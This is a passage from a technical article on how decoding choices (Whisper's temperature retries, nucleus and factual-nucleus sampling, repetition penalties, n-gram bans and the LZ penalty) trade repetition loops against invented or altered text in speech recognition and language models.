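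The results became repeatable, because decoding at temperature 0 involves no random draws. But repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast.

Whisper's creators explained the trade-off in a reply that the GDELT Project quotes. When the retries reach a temperature of 1.0, they said, the output is less likely to be a loop but "also less likely to be correct". Their explanation matches the arithmetic above, but they gave no measurements with it.

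The comparison is good evidence that Whisper can loop badly on real audio without its retries. It is weaker evidence that the text supplied by the retries is accurate. The GDELT Project did not score either version against a correct transcript, so some of the recovered half may be invented.

Turning off the increments may also have made the loops worse by keeping repeated text in the decoder's context. Whisper drops earlier text from that context only after an attempt at a temperature above 0.5. If the temperature stays at 0, a loop in one window becomes context for the next. Since repeated text makes further repetition more likely, one bad window could cause loops in many that follow. The GDELT Project's result therefore reflects the loss of both the retries and this context reset.

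That may also be why the effect was so much larger than in OpenAI's benchmark, which compared results with and without retries before adding text from earlier windows as context. The recordings also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. Running the same audio with retries on and off, with and without earlier text as context, would test this explanation.

### Retrying only where a loop appears

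*CAST* describes a television captioning system at Warner Bros. Discovery that uses the retries more selectively. The system, which entered production in August 2026, first transcribes every speech segment with Whisper large-v3 at temperature 0. It then runs the loop detector described earlier and sends only the flagged segments for repair.

Repair begins by retrying the segment with the full series of temperatures from 0 to 1.0. If the result still loops, the system splits the audio. It first tries a cut where it estimates the loop began, then tries cuts at one-second steps back from the end of the segment. It accepts the first cut that leaves both halves free of loops. If only the last second still loops, it keeps the text before that second. If no cut works, it keeps the original transcript, so a failed repair never deletes words.

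Across 100 programmes, retrying cleared 37 of the 55 flagged segments, and the other 18 went on to splitting. The search tried 156 cuts for those 18, with a median of 7 and a maximum of 29 per segment.

Unlike retrying at a higher temperature, splitting changes the audio that the model receives. This could help with loops that persist at every temperature, as in the 18 segments, because the experiment by Glazer and colleagues suggested that Whisper's loops depend on how the decoder processes the audio.

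Here, "cleared" means only that the retry produced some text and that text passed the loop detector, so an invented line of dialogue would have counted as cleared. The researchers acknowledge that they had no hallucination labels for this run and did not test the system with its repair stage turned off. The complete system had a word error rate of 5.36%, against 6.99% for the WhisperX pipeline it replaced, but it also changed how the audio was cleaned, divided and routed. So few segments were flagged that the repairs probably contributed little to the difference.

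Keeping the original text when repair fails makes sense for captioning, where a human reviewer edits the transcript next. *CAST* argues that editors can remove unwanted words on sight but have to listen to the audio to find missing ones. Editors can spot a loop on sight, but they are much less likely to spot a fluent sentence that nobody said, because it looks like any other line of dialogue. For an editor who works mainly from the text, a loop that survives could be less harmful than a retry that replaces it with such a sentence.

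### Invented passages in aphasia recordings

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of Whisper's hallucinations. It used AphasiaBank recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and recordings of a control group without it. Healthcare Brew (2024) reports that the study divided the audio into 13,140 ten-second segments and found hallucinations in 187 (1.4%). About 38% of the hallucinations contained explicit harms, such as invented violence or false claims of authority.

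In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker was describing a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added text that mentions a "terror knife" and someone who "killed a number of people".

Hallucinations were more common for people whose recordings contained a larger share of time without speech. Silence at the beginning or end of a file also seemed to trigger them. Both findings fit the idea that the decoder relies on patterns learned from text when the audio provides little information.

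The umbrella example suggests that the retries may have produced these passages. It wanders from one subject to another and its grammar breaks down, which is more typical of random sampling than of greedy decoding. Such text would probably have a low average log-probability, so it could easily be a last attempt that Whisper kept after all the others had failed. But Whisper also hallucinates sentences at temperature 0, as Zolkepli's tests on room tone showed, so the style of one passage isn't enough to determine whether a retry produced it.

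The design of *Careless Whisper* also can't show whether the retries were responsible. The study used OpenAI's online service in April, May and December 2023, with no prompts and a fixed temperature setting. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service retries automatically when the temperature is set to 0. Finding out whether the retries were responsible would require comparing the same segments with retries on and off, or checking whether the 187 segments came from higher temperatures than the rest. The study instead audited the service as customers used it.

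The researchers also tested services from Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no hallucinations of this kind. This shows the problem is avoidable, but those companies use different models as well as different decoding rules.

A later test suggests that loops and inventions are linked. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version of Whisper adapted for word-for-word transcripts. On the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had identified hallucinations, it produced no harmful inventions but fell into loops on 10 of them. Some audio that led one version of the model to invent text therefore led another to repeat itself, as one would expect if both failures come from weak evidence in the audio. This doesn't test retrying, though, because the adapted model has different weights.

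OpenAI's documentation identifies whisper-1, the model behind the service, as the open-source version 2 of Whisper. Anyone with access to AphasiaBank can therefore still test the effect of the retries directly, even after OpenAI shuts whisper-1 down on February 26, 2027. They can run the open model on the same segments with the retries on and off, then have people listen to every segment where the two transcripts differ.

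## Random sampling as a cure for repetition in language models

Whisper adds randomness only after an attempt has failed a test. Chatbots and other language models usually sample every token from the start, mainly to avoid repetition. Holtzman and colleagues made the case for sampling in 2019. They gave GPT-2 the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method they compared. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

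| Method | Texts ending in repetition | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 67% |
| Beam search with 16 beams | 28.94% | 68% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 4% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 | 0.66% | 10% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 8% |

The last column converts the paper's perplexity scores into the probability that GPT-2 assigned to a typical token. GPT-2 assigns far higher probability to text produced by greedy decoding and beam search than to human writing. People often choose words that are somewhat hard to predict, perhaps because stating the obvious has little point. Searching for the most probable text therefore leads away from human writing, and with GPT-2 it often ends in a loop.

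This argument applies to open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem in tasks such as translation, where the source text limits the output.

### Cutting off the unlikely tail

Sampling from all tokens removed the loops but often produced nonsense. Continuing a news story about stranded whales, GPT-2 generated a passage about a migration of "umidauda", apparently an invented species of bird. The nonsense comes from the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are very improbable individually but not collectively. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tokens from it, and each one becomes context for everything that follows.

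Nucleus sampling removes the tail before drawing. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps them from the top down until their total reaches a chosen value *p*. It then divides each remaining probability by the total for the tokens it kept, *p′*:

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/p' & \text{if } x \text{ is in the nucleus} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, the probabilities after "Bring a warm" were 67% for "coat", 24% for "boat" and 9% for "goat". With *p* = 0.9, the nucleus contains "coat" and "boat", which total 91%. Their new probabilities are about 73% and 27%, and "goat" can no longer be chosen. The nucleus shrinks to a single token when that token is very likely and can grow to hundreds when many words would fit. An older method, top-*k* sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, so it tends to keep too many in the first case and too few in the second.

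Nucleus sampling also did best in an evaluation that combined the model's probabilities with people's ratings of how typical each text seemed. It scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for sampling from all tokens. But typical text need not be true, and Holtzman and colleagues did not check any facts. Even their nucleus-sampled story about whales drifted to the subject of birds.

### The cost in factual errors

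Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured the loss of factual accuracy that accompanies this fluency. They gave five language models thousands of opening sentences, some true and some false, and checked the continuations against Wikipedia. The models had between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and all had learned from the same text.

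The main measure, named-entity error, is the share of names in the output that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are the results for true opening sentences:

| Parameters | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, nucleus (*p* = 0.9) | Entity error, greedy | Entity error, nucleus | Increase in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 59.06% | 0.58% | 48.55% | 63.69% | 15.1 |
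| 357 million | 45.18% | 0.55% | 43.04% | 56.70% | 13.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 33.13% | 0.24% | 39.87% | 52.42% | 12.6 |
| 8.3 billion | 19.41% | 0.11% | 28.06% | 40.59% | 12.5 |
| 530 billion | 15.88% | 0.13% | 20.85% | 33.30% | 12.5 |

At every model size, nucleus sampling almost eliminated repetition but increased the error rate. For the largest model, it also lowered the entailment ratio from 31.94% to 11.80%. This ratio is the share of outputs that a separate model classifies as following from sentences in Wikipedia.

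A single unlikely token can make a sentence false, as when "1962" replaces "1961" as the year of Barack Obama's birth. Both years are grammatical and plausible, so the false sentence doesn't look wrong.

Sampling can replace an obvious repetition with a false claim that is harder to notice. In one example, the largest model was given an opening sentence about Leonardo DiCaprio's supporting role in *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*. With greedy decoding, it wrote that the film was shot in Endora, Iowa, and repeated the sentence until it reached the length limit. With nucleus sampling, it wrote that DiCaprio had badly wanted the lead but gave it to Johnny Depp after realising how long the lines would take to learn. Both statements are false (Endora is the fictional town where the story is set), but the anecdote could pass for film trivia.

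The models were still unreliable with greedy decoding. About a fifth of the names in the largest model's greedy output had no support, and the output named Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks as the author of the novel behind *The Best of Me*. The choice of model mattered more than the decoding method. With sampling, the largest model still made fewer errors than the 1.3-billion-parameter model did without it.

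The automatic measures are only moderately trustworthy. On 200 outputs, they correlated strongly with one researcher's labels (0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for entity error). The correlations were much weaker, at 0.47 and −0.46, with labels from a majority vote that included two paid annotators. An increase that appears on both measures and at all five sizes is hard to dismiss, but its exact magnitude is uncertain.

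### Do loops flatter greedy decoding?

A loop could lower the entity error without making the text more accurate. Suppose an output contains one supported name and one unsupported name, for an error of 50%. If the model repeats the supported name nine more times and every mention counts, the error falls to 9%.

Lee and colleagues define the measure over the set of names in the output. A set would normally count each name once, which would prevent the problem in its simplest form. A looping text still has an advantage because it stops introducing new names, and the facts a model gives first tend to be its most reliable. The measure can also count false sentences as supported. An article about *What's Eating Gilbert Grape* is likely to mention Endora, so the claim about where the film was shot would pass.

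The results suggest that this advantage is small. Greedy repetition fell by almost three-quarters between the smallest and largest models, from 59% to 16%. If loops were the main reason for greedy decoding's lower error, the error gap between the two methods should have shrunk by a similar proportion. It shrank only from 15.1 points to 12.5, so most of the extra error from sampling seems to be real.

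### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce that cost by changing how much randomness the model gets within each sentence. They reasoned that a sentence can begin in many ways without becoming false. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing, but few of the words that could come next would make the sentence true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, sets the size of the nucleus for the *t*-th token of a sentence to

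$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1})$$

With *p* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.9 and *ω* = 0.3, it works as follows:

1. Draw the first token of the sentence from a nucleus of 0.9.
2. Multiply the value by 0.9 after each token, which gives 0.81 for the second token, 0.73 for the third and 0.66 for the fourth.
3. Stop reducing it at 0.3, which it reaches at the twelfth token.
4. Return to 0.9 after a full stop.

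In the coat example, the method could choose "boat" as the third token of the sentence but not as the fourth, because by then "coat" alone fills the nucleus. Once the nucleus threshold falls to 0.3, the method behaves like greedy decoding whenever the top token has a probability of at least 30%.

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In the table, all the sampling methods start from *p* = 0.9, and the opening sentences are true.

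| Method | Repetition | Entity error | Entailment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 33.1% | 39.9% | 12.9% |
| Ordinary nucleus sampling | 0.2% | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Shrinking nucleus, no reset (*λ* = 0.9) | 30.7% | 41.1% | 10.8% |
| Shrinking nucleus with reset (*λ* = 0.9) | 10.3% | 41.5% | 10.3% |
| Shrinking nucleus with reset (*λ* = 0.5) | 17.8% | 39.3% | 12.8% |
| Full method (*λ* = 0.9, *ω* = 0.3) | 7.1% | 42.1% | 10.1% |
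| Full method (*λ* = 0.9, *ω* = 0.7) | 1.2% | 46.2% | 5.0% |

The reset accounts for most of the benefit. Adding it cut repetition by two-thirds and raised the entity error by only 0.4 points. Many loops repeat whole sentences, so a little randomness at the start of the next sentence can be enough to escape them, and it does little harm there. The row with *λ* = 0.5 has about half as much repetition as greedy decoding and a slightly lower error, which is further evidence that loops do not explain greedy decoding's accuracy.

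At a floor of 0.3, the full method achieved about 79% of ordinary nucleus sampling's reduction in repetition, with about 18% of its increase in entity error. This is a much better trade-off, but about 7% of the output was still repetitive, and raising the floor to remove most of the remaining loops brought back half of the extra errors.

Changing the model helped more. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence, and had it learn only from the second half of each sentence. This cut its entity error with ordinary nucleus sampling from 33.3% to 18.3%. Factual-nucleus sampling reduced the error further, to 14.5%.

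### Repeats and inventions in lists of facts

In their fact-listing experiment, Ivgi and colleagues avoided the problem of loops that repeat a true statement by judging each fact as correct or false only on its first appearance and counting every later copy as a repeat. A model that gave one correct answer 25 times would score one correct answer and 24 repeats.

The main test had 95 questions, each asking for 25 entries from a well-known list that has fewer, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The earlier result that higher temperatures reduce repeats but add false answers and lose correct ones also held for other models and for nucleus sampling.

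Part of that result follows from the design of the task, which makes it very likely that reducing repeats will increase false answers. In one example, a model had to list 25 planets in the solar system. It gave the eight planets, then Pluto and four smaller bodies, and filled the last 12 places by repeating the names of those four. After the eighth planet, no correct answers remained, so any method that prevented the repeats would have had to produce more false answers or end the list.

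The loss of correct answers is the stronger evidence against sampling because it does not follow from the design. If a model gives the first token of a correct answer a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always selects it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it 49% of the time. Loops can't explain the loss either, because repeating a correct answer earns no extra credit.

Ivgi and colleagues argue that these failures come in a fixed order as models get stronger. The weakest models repeat themselves word for word. Somewhat stronger ones produce what the paper calls degenerate text, such as the same facts in new wording or a list of web addresses that differ by a letter. The strongest models invent facts. The researchers found the same order whether models became stronger through more parameters, more training text, or extra training to follow instructions. For example, one 6.9-billion-parameter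 model mostly repeated facts early in its training, but later gave more correct answers and more false ones.

Within a single answer, the order is usually reversed, and the model invents items before it starts repeating itself, as in the list of planets. This suggests that a model repeats itself when it has run out of plausible things to write.

The researchers also asked about people who did not exist, including a fictitious manga artist. False answers made up about 15% of the lists from models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% of those from larger ones. Nearly all the instruction-trained models gave more false answers when told to list only facts they were sure of. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception to the general pattern because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

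This result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, whose larger models made fewer errors, because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the proportion of unsupported names in ordinary text, while Ivgi and colleagues counted answers to questions chosen to exhaust a model's knowledge. A larger model can be more accurate overall and still invent more answers when its knowledge runs out.

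If stronger models loop less, sampling has less repetition to remove. Lee and colleagues found that sampling reduced repetition by 58 points in the smallest model and increased error by 15 points. In the largest model, it reduced repetition by 16 points and increased error by 12, so each point of repetition removed added about three times as much error as in the smallest model.

Both studies measured factuality, and sampling may do less harm when a source limits what the model can write. Both also used old models. Lee and colleagues used models from 2022 or earlier, and the newest model in the other study came from the Llama 3 family, released in 2024.

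### Reasoning models

By that explanation, loops should have become rare as models improved. But they returned with reasoning models, which often revisit earlier steps in their working. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

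Every model looped at a temperature of 0, with rates ranging from 4% to 76% of answers. The highest rate came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on the output of its much larger R1. Loops became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings.

Pipis and colleagues also plot accuracy against temperature for each model, and they report that in many reasoning models accuracy can improve substantially as the temperature rises. This is the opposite of what happened with Wikipedia facts, probably because loops affect the two scores differently. A repeated sentence about a film does not lower the entity score, but a solution that loops until it reaches the length limit usually gives no answer and counts as wrong, so almost anything that ends the loop can only help.

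Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models are an exception. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated a line about producing it in plain text, which is why they looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. In these cases, randomness would only stop the repetition at the end of a solution that was already complete.

The accuracy figures are averages over many answers, so they do not show how often an answer that escapes a loop becomes correct. In a case study of this question, the researchers cut off a solution by OpenThinker3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, just as its final loop began. They had that model and the larger model that had taught it continue from the same point. With greedy decoding, all five of the small model's continuations looped and none of the larger model's did.

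They also sampled 50 continuations from each and asked GPT-5 to check whether they contained any of the insights needed to solve the problem.

| Temperature | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

Raising the temperature helped the small model, but even at 1.0 most of its continuations contained no useful insight. This result comes from only one problem, and another model graded the continuations. Still, it shows how a method can be good at ending loops but often fail to produce anything useful in their place.

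The experiments on graphs show more clearly when sampling works. In the case described earlier, a network could not tell the right path from four wrong ones and kept going back to the start. To teach exploration, the researchers trained another network on examples that sometimes took a wrong path before finding the right one. At a temperature of 1, this network reached the goal 72% of the time, whereas a perfect learner almost always would. It also took 67 steps on average instead of 25.

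In a second case, nothing was hard to learn. The training examples chose among five paths at random, and the network's learned probabilities were off by only about five percentage points from the correct 20% each. But the network tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the fork, so greedy decoding repeatedly tried the same one or two and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, the success rate rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the solutions were as short as a perfect learner's.

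Sampling can almost completely cure repetition when the right choice is nearly as probable as the one that greedy decoding keeps making. When the model has not learned which choice is right, sampling ends many loops, but the choice is still a guess. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this reason. Even when real models stopped looping at higher temperatures, the smaller ones still wrote longer solutions than their teacher models.

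### Developers' advice on temperature

Developers of reasoning models now warn users against greedy decoding. For R1, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Repetition results from too little randomness and incoherence from too much. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.95 for Qwen3 when it reasons before answering. The team also tells users, in capital letters, not to use greedy decoding because it can worsen performance and cause endless repetition.

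Some newer recommended temperatures are higher. Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, says that DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its V4 Pro model and that lower values can make the reasoning collapse and the answers worse. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a user named PhilippeEiffel quotes settings for Qwen3.6 that use the same temperature for reasoning tasks in the mode without extended thinking. Those settings also penalize tokens that have already appeared, which suggests that the developers did not expect sampling alone to prevent repetition.

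This advice comes from people who have tested the models extensively, and it agrees with the contest results. But it does not include measurements of how many loops each temperature prevents or how many false statements each adds.

DeepSeek's benchmark results show how unreliable a single sampled answer can be. The company drew 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. One of the models it tested was the small model that looped on 76% of its greedy answers in the tests by Pipis and colleagues. On the 2024 contest, 28.9% of that model's sampled answers were correct. Taking the most common of the 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 52.7%. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct ones agree, so voting removes some of the errors that a single draw would leave.

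Voting works here because every answer is a single number. It is much harder to apply to a biography or an explanation, where two correct texts may share few sentences. Most chatbot users also see only one sample. With this small model, a student who asked for one solution would get a wrong answer about seven times in ten, often after a page of working that looks complete.

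## Repetition penalties and bans on repeated phrases

Sampling ends a loop only when a random draw lands on a different token. Repetition penalties and phrase bans act more directly, by lowering the scores of tokens already in the text. They need no randomness, so a developer can keep greedy decoding and get the same output on every run. But they usually apply at every step, even when nothing is wrong with the output, whereas Whisper retries only the windows that fail a test.

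### How the rules work

Keskar and colleagues introduced the best-known repetition penalty in *CTRL* (2019). Before the softmax, it divides the score of every token the model has already generated by a number *θ*, with *θ* = 1 having no effect. They found that greedy decoding with *θ* at about 1.2 balanced truthfulness and lack of repetition well, but noted that this works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

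Division has the wrong effect on negative scores. Dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.67, which makes the token more likely. Software therefore multiplies negative scores instead, as a comment in the code of MindNLP, a language-processing library, explains. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, write the rule for a repeated token with score *u* as

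$$u' = \begin{cases} u/\theta & \text{if } u > 0 \\ u \times \theta & \text{if } u \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the score instead. If a token has already appeared *c* times, its new score is

$$u' = u - \alpha_{\text{presence}}\,[c > 0] - \alpha_{\text{frequency}}\,c$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. The presence penalty is the same after one use as after fifty. The frequency penalty grows with each use, so it eventually outweighs any preference for a token. If a model keeps giving one token a probability of 99% and an unused rival 1%, a frequency penalty of 0.5 puts the rival ahead after ten uses.

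An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens, and an n-gram ban prevents any sequence of that length from occurring twice. At each step, the software looks at the last *n* − 1 tokens, finds every earlier place where they occur, and sets the score of each token that followed them to minus infinity. The model then can't generate those tokens, however probable it had made them.

The rules also differ in which text they count.

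| Rule | Effect on repeated text | Text it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | Divides or multiplies the token's score | Prompt and output |
| Presence penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount once | Output only |
| Frequency penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount for each use | Output only |
| N-gram ban | Rules out the token that would complete the repeat | Prompt and output |

The entries for the three penalties follow vLLM's *sampling params*, and the last row follows Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*. Hugging Face's Transformers library also includes the prompt in its repetition penalty by default, though developers can exclude it. *CTRL* applied its formula only to generated tokens.

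The difference matters when the prompt contains the source. If a user pastes a medical record into a chatbot and asks for a summary, a penalty that counts the prompt lowers the score of every word in the record before the model has written anything. Models with a separate encoder, such as Whisper, are less affected because the source isn't part of the text that the decoder continues.

### How a penalty can change a dose

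Suppose a record says "50 mg", and the summary has already used "50" once and needs it again. The model gives "50" a score of 4.0 and "15" a score of 3.0. Assume each number is a single token and all other tokens have negligible probability. Without a penalty, "50" has a probability of 73%. A repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers its score to 3.33 and its probability to 58%. A penalty of 1.5 lowers them to 2.67 and 42%, so greedy decoding writes "15".

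The size of the effect depends on something that has no bearing on what the model predicts. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so two models can make identical predictions from very different scores. The penalty treats them differently:

| Scores for "50" and "15" | Probability of "50", no penalty | With a penalty of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 13 | 73% | 21% |
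| 4 and 3 | 73% | 58% |
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 70% |
| −6 and −7 | 73% | 45% |

A setting that is harmless in one model can therefore cause errors in another. Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem because subtraction has the same effect whatever the overall level of the logits, but they can still change the dose. With a frequency penalty of 0.3, "50" is still narrowly the most likely token after three uses but not after four, so a long summary could give the right dose four times and the wrong one the fifth time.

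If the record also mentions 15 mg of another drug, a penalty that counts tokens in the prompt lowers the scores of both "15" and "50". With a penalty of 1.2, "50" then has a probability of 70%, almost the same as before. The penalty does the most harm when the competing number appears nowhere in the source, so that a model choosing it would be inventing it.

Repetition penalties and phrase bans are most likely to cause errors in tasks that require copying, because the correct next token is often one that has already appeared. A storyteller can replace a second "ferry" with "boat" without misleading anyone, but doses, surnames and account numbers have no synonyms. Programs must use the same variable name every time, tables repeat their markup in every row, and songs repeat their refrains.

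Under greedy decoding, a repetition penalty changes a copied token only if it lowers that token's score below another's. For example, if "50" scores 14 and the next-best token scores 9, "50" still wins after a penalty of 1.2. Models often have that large a lead when copying clear text. Penalties are most likely to corrupt copying when the source is hard to read or hear, which is also when loops tend to occur.

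### Bans on repeated phrases

A ban on repeated phrases can block a token even when the model is confident in it. Suppose a loudspeaker announces "The ferry leaves at nine" twice, and each word is one token. With a ban on repeated 3-grams, the model can write the sentence once, but after writing "The ferry" a second time it can't write "leaves", however clear the audio is. It might choose "departs", which preserves the meaning, or a word that changes it. If a speaker says "no" twelve times in a row, the transcript can include at most three of them, because a fourth would repeat the sequence "no no no".

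The same ban handles invented text poorly. If Whisper starts repeating "thank you for watching" over engine noise, the first copy contains no repeated 3-gram, so it stays in the transcript. The second copy gets as far as "thank you" before the ban blocks "for", and the model must continue with other words that nobody said.

Hugging Face advises developers to use n-gram bans with care, because a 2-gram ban could prevent an article about New York from naming the city more than once. The effect is milder in its own demonstration, where DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, completes "Today I" as "Today I'm not sure if I'm going to be able to do it." That sentence has no loop to remove, but a 2-gram ban still eliminates the second "I'm" and changes the sentence to one about getting "a better understanding of the nature of this issue".

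Bans of this kind suit short summaries better. *The Summary Loop* (2021) observes that 3-grams seldom repeat in common summarisation datasets, and treats any repeat as a sign of failure when training a summariser. A ban on repeated 3-grams should therefore rarely block correct wording in such summaries, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to hour-long transcripts, contracts or code.

Banning only longer repeated sequences is safer, because people repeat ten words exactly far less often than three, but it lets a loop run longer before the ban takes effect. A newer option in vLLM instead detects when a pattern has recurred a chosen number of times, such as three. Like Whisper's compression test, it allows some repetition before it triggers.

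### A test on a copying task

Few studies seem to have tested directly whether penalties make summaries, transcripts or document-based answers less faithful. Ivgi and colleagues left penalties to future work, though their lists of facts would have been a natural place to test them. The closest evidence comes from grammar correction, where the output should match the input except where it corrects mistakes.

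Staruch and Graliński tested three open models with 4 to 22 billion parameters on grammar correction in English, German and Ukrainian. They used each model as released with detailed instructions, fine-tuned on the task with those instructions, and fine-tuned without them. All 27 combinations of model, language and setup used greedy decoding and a repetition penalty that also applied to tokens in the text to be corrected.

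With repetition penalties above 1, the models corrected more real mistakes but also changed more text that was already right. In one example, the strongest penalty led a model to replace "in spite of" with "despite", and in another, a higher penalty turned "criminal life" into "criminal lifestyle".

In all 27 combinations, the best repetition penalty was below 1, which makes the model more likely to reuse tokens. The biggest improvement came from the 22-billion-parameter model on Ukrainian without extra training, where a penalty of 0.90 raised precision (the share of the model's changes that were needed) by 11.75 points. In seven of the nine combinations without extra training, the best value was 0.90, the lowest tested, so even lower values might have done better.

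The choice of measure partly explains this. Staruch and Graliński ranked the settings by a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall, which favours cautious editing. A teacher who wants to catch every mistake might prefer a value above 1, but precision matters more for faithfulness because an unnecessary change departs from the source.

Small changes to the penalty had large effects. In a 9-billion-parameter model trained for the task, raising it from 1 to 1.05 lowered precision on verb corrections by 11 points and raised recall by 8. Models with extra training were more sensitive than those without it, as we would expect from the dose example. Staruch and Graliński suggest that the training had changed the size or spread of the models' scores. Given these results, the commonly recommended value of 1.2 looks very high for this kind of work.

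*DoLa* (2023) presents a decoding method that compares a model's layers to improve its factual accuracy, but the method sometimes produces repetitive text. Adding a repetition penalty improved the method's results on two sets of reasoning questions, one of them made up of school arithmetic problems, but made the ordinary model worse on both. Penalties seem to help when there is repetition to remove and to reduce accuracy otherwise.

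### Long reasoning and the LZ penalty

Reasoning models loop often under greedy decoding, so penalties should help them most. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They used questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted an answer as a loop if the same text recurred at least 20 times and GPT-4o also judged it to be a malfunction.

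Neither standard penalty reliably prevented loops. At its best setting, the repetition penalty left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. Stronger settings led to many more loops. With a repetition penalty of 1.5, QwQ-32B looped in up to 86.9% of science answers and 90% of mathematics answers, depending on the temperature. Frequency penalties caused loops in up to 59.6% of science answers and 86.7% of mathematics answers.

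The formulas help explain why a penalty on repetition causes so much of it. The repetition penalty doesn't grow with the number of repeats. After a few thousand tokens, nearly every word the model needs has appeared at least once, so the penalty applies to nearly all of them and no longer favours one over another. If two tokens have positive scores and both have appeared, dividing both scores by 1.2 leaves them in the same order, and a loop made of such tokens can continue.

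Ginart and colleagues argue that a higher setting also spoils the text by stopping the model from using spaces, full stops and other essential tokens. Frequency penalties have the same effect more gradually, because the penalty on a common token keeps growing as the answer gets longer. The model then repeats one token until its penalty becomes too large, then does the same with another.

Their alternative, the LZ penalty, applies the idea behind Whisper's compression test at every step. It works out, for each possible next token, how many extra bits a compressor would need to store the text with that token added, and adds 0.15 points to the token's score for each bit. It looks back over roughly the last 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are three cases:

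- A token that doesn't appear in that stretch costs the compressor about 17 bits, so it gains about 2.5 points.
- A token that appears there but wouldn't extend a repeated sequence gains an amount that depends on how long ago it occurred. At a distance of 64 tokens it costs 6 bits and gains 0.9 points.
- A token that would extend a repeated sequence gains nothing and can lose up to 0.15 points.

With this penalty, both models almost never looped under greedy decoding, and their accuracy didn't fall. The penalty slowed generation by about half a percent at most. It is clearly better than the standard penalties for preventing loops in this setting.

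It may not be safer for copying. In the dose example, if "50" was last used 64 tokens ago and "15" is absent from the recent text, the same formula changes their scores to 4.9 and about 5.5, and the probability of "50" falls from 73% to roughly 34%. If "50" would also continue a repeated phrase such as "take 50", its probability drops below 20%. The penalty can change the gap between two tokens' scores by at most about 2.7 points, so greedy decoding still copies any token whose score leads by more than that. This may be why accuracy on the exam questions held up. But an exam score depends mainly on the final answer, and the experiments didn't include any task that required faithful copying. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that a model using the penalty might do badly when asked to repeat a letter 100 times.

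They also note that recent chat models mostly do not need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding. In many current systems, a penalty left on by habit may prevent little repetition but could still alter text that the model would have copied correctly.

### Drift, early endings and mixed languages

Some researchers have recommended repetition penalties as a more truthful alternative to random sampling. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, were concerned that sampling makes language models invent more. They combined greedy decoding with a strong repetition penalty of 1.5, applied only to the last 100 tokens, and tested this on GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their diversity score rises as repetition falls. Their coherence score estimates how well a continuation follows from its opening, and values nearer zero are better.

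| Method | Diversity | Coherence | Tokens that greedy decoding would also have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 15% | −0.68 | 92% |
| Contrastive search | 91% | −1.38 | 77% |
| Nucleus sampling | 92% | −2.13 | 54% |
| Penalty decoding | 99% | −2.15 | 56% |

At this strength, the penalty removed the loops without adding randomness, but it also overrode the model's first choice for 44% of tokens, nearly as often as nucleus sampling did. The text moved away from its opening about as much as it did with nucleus sampling.

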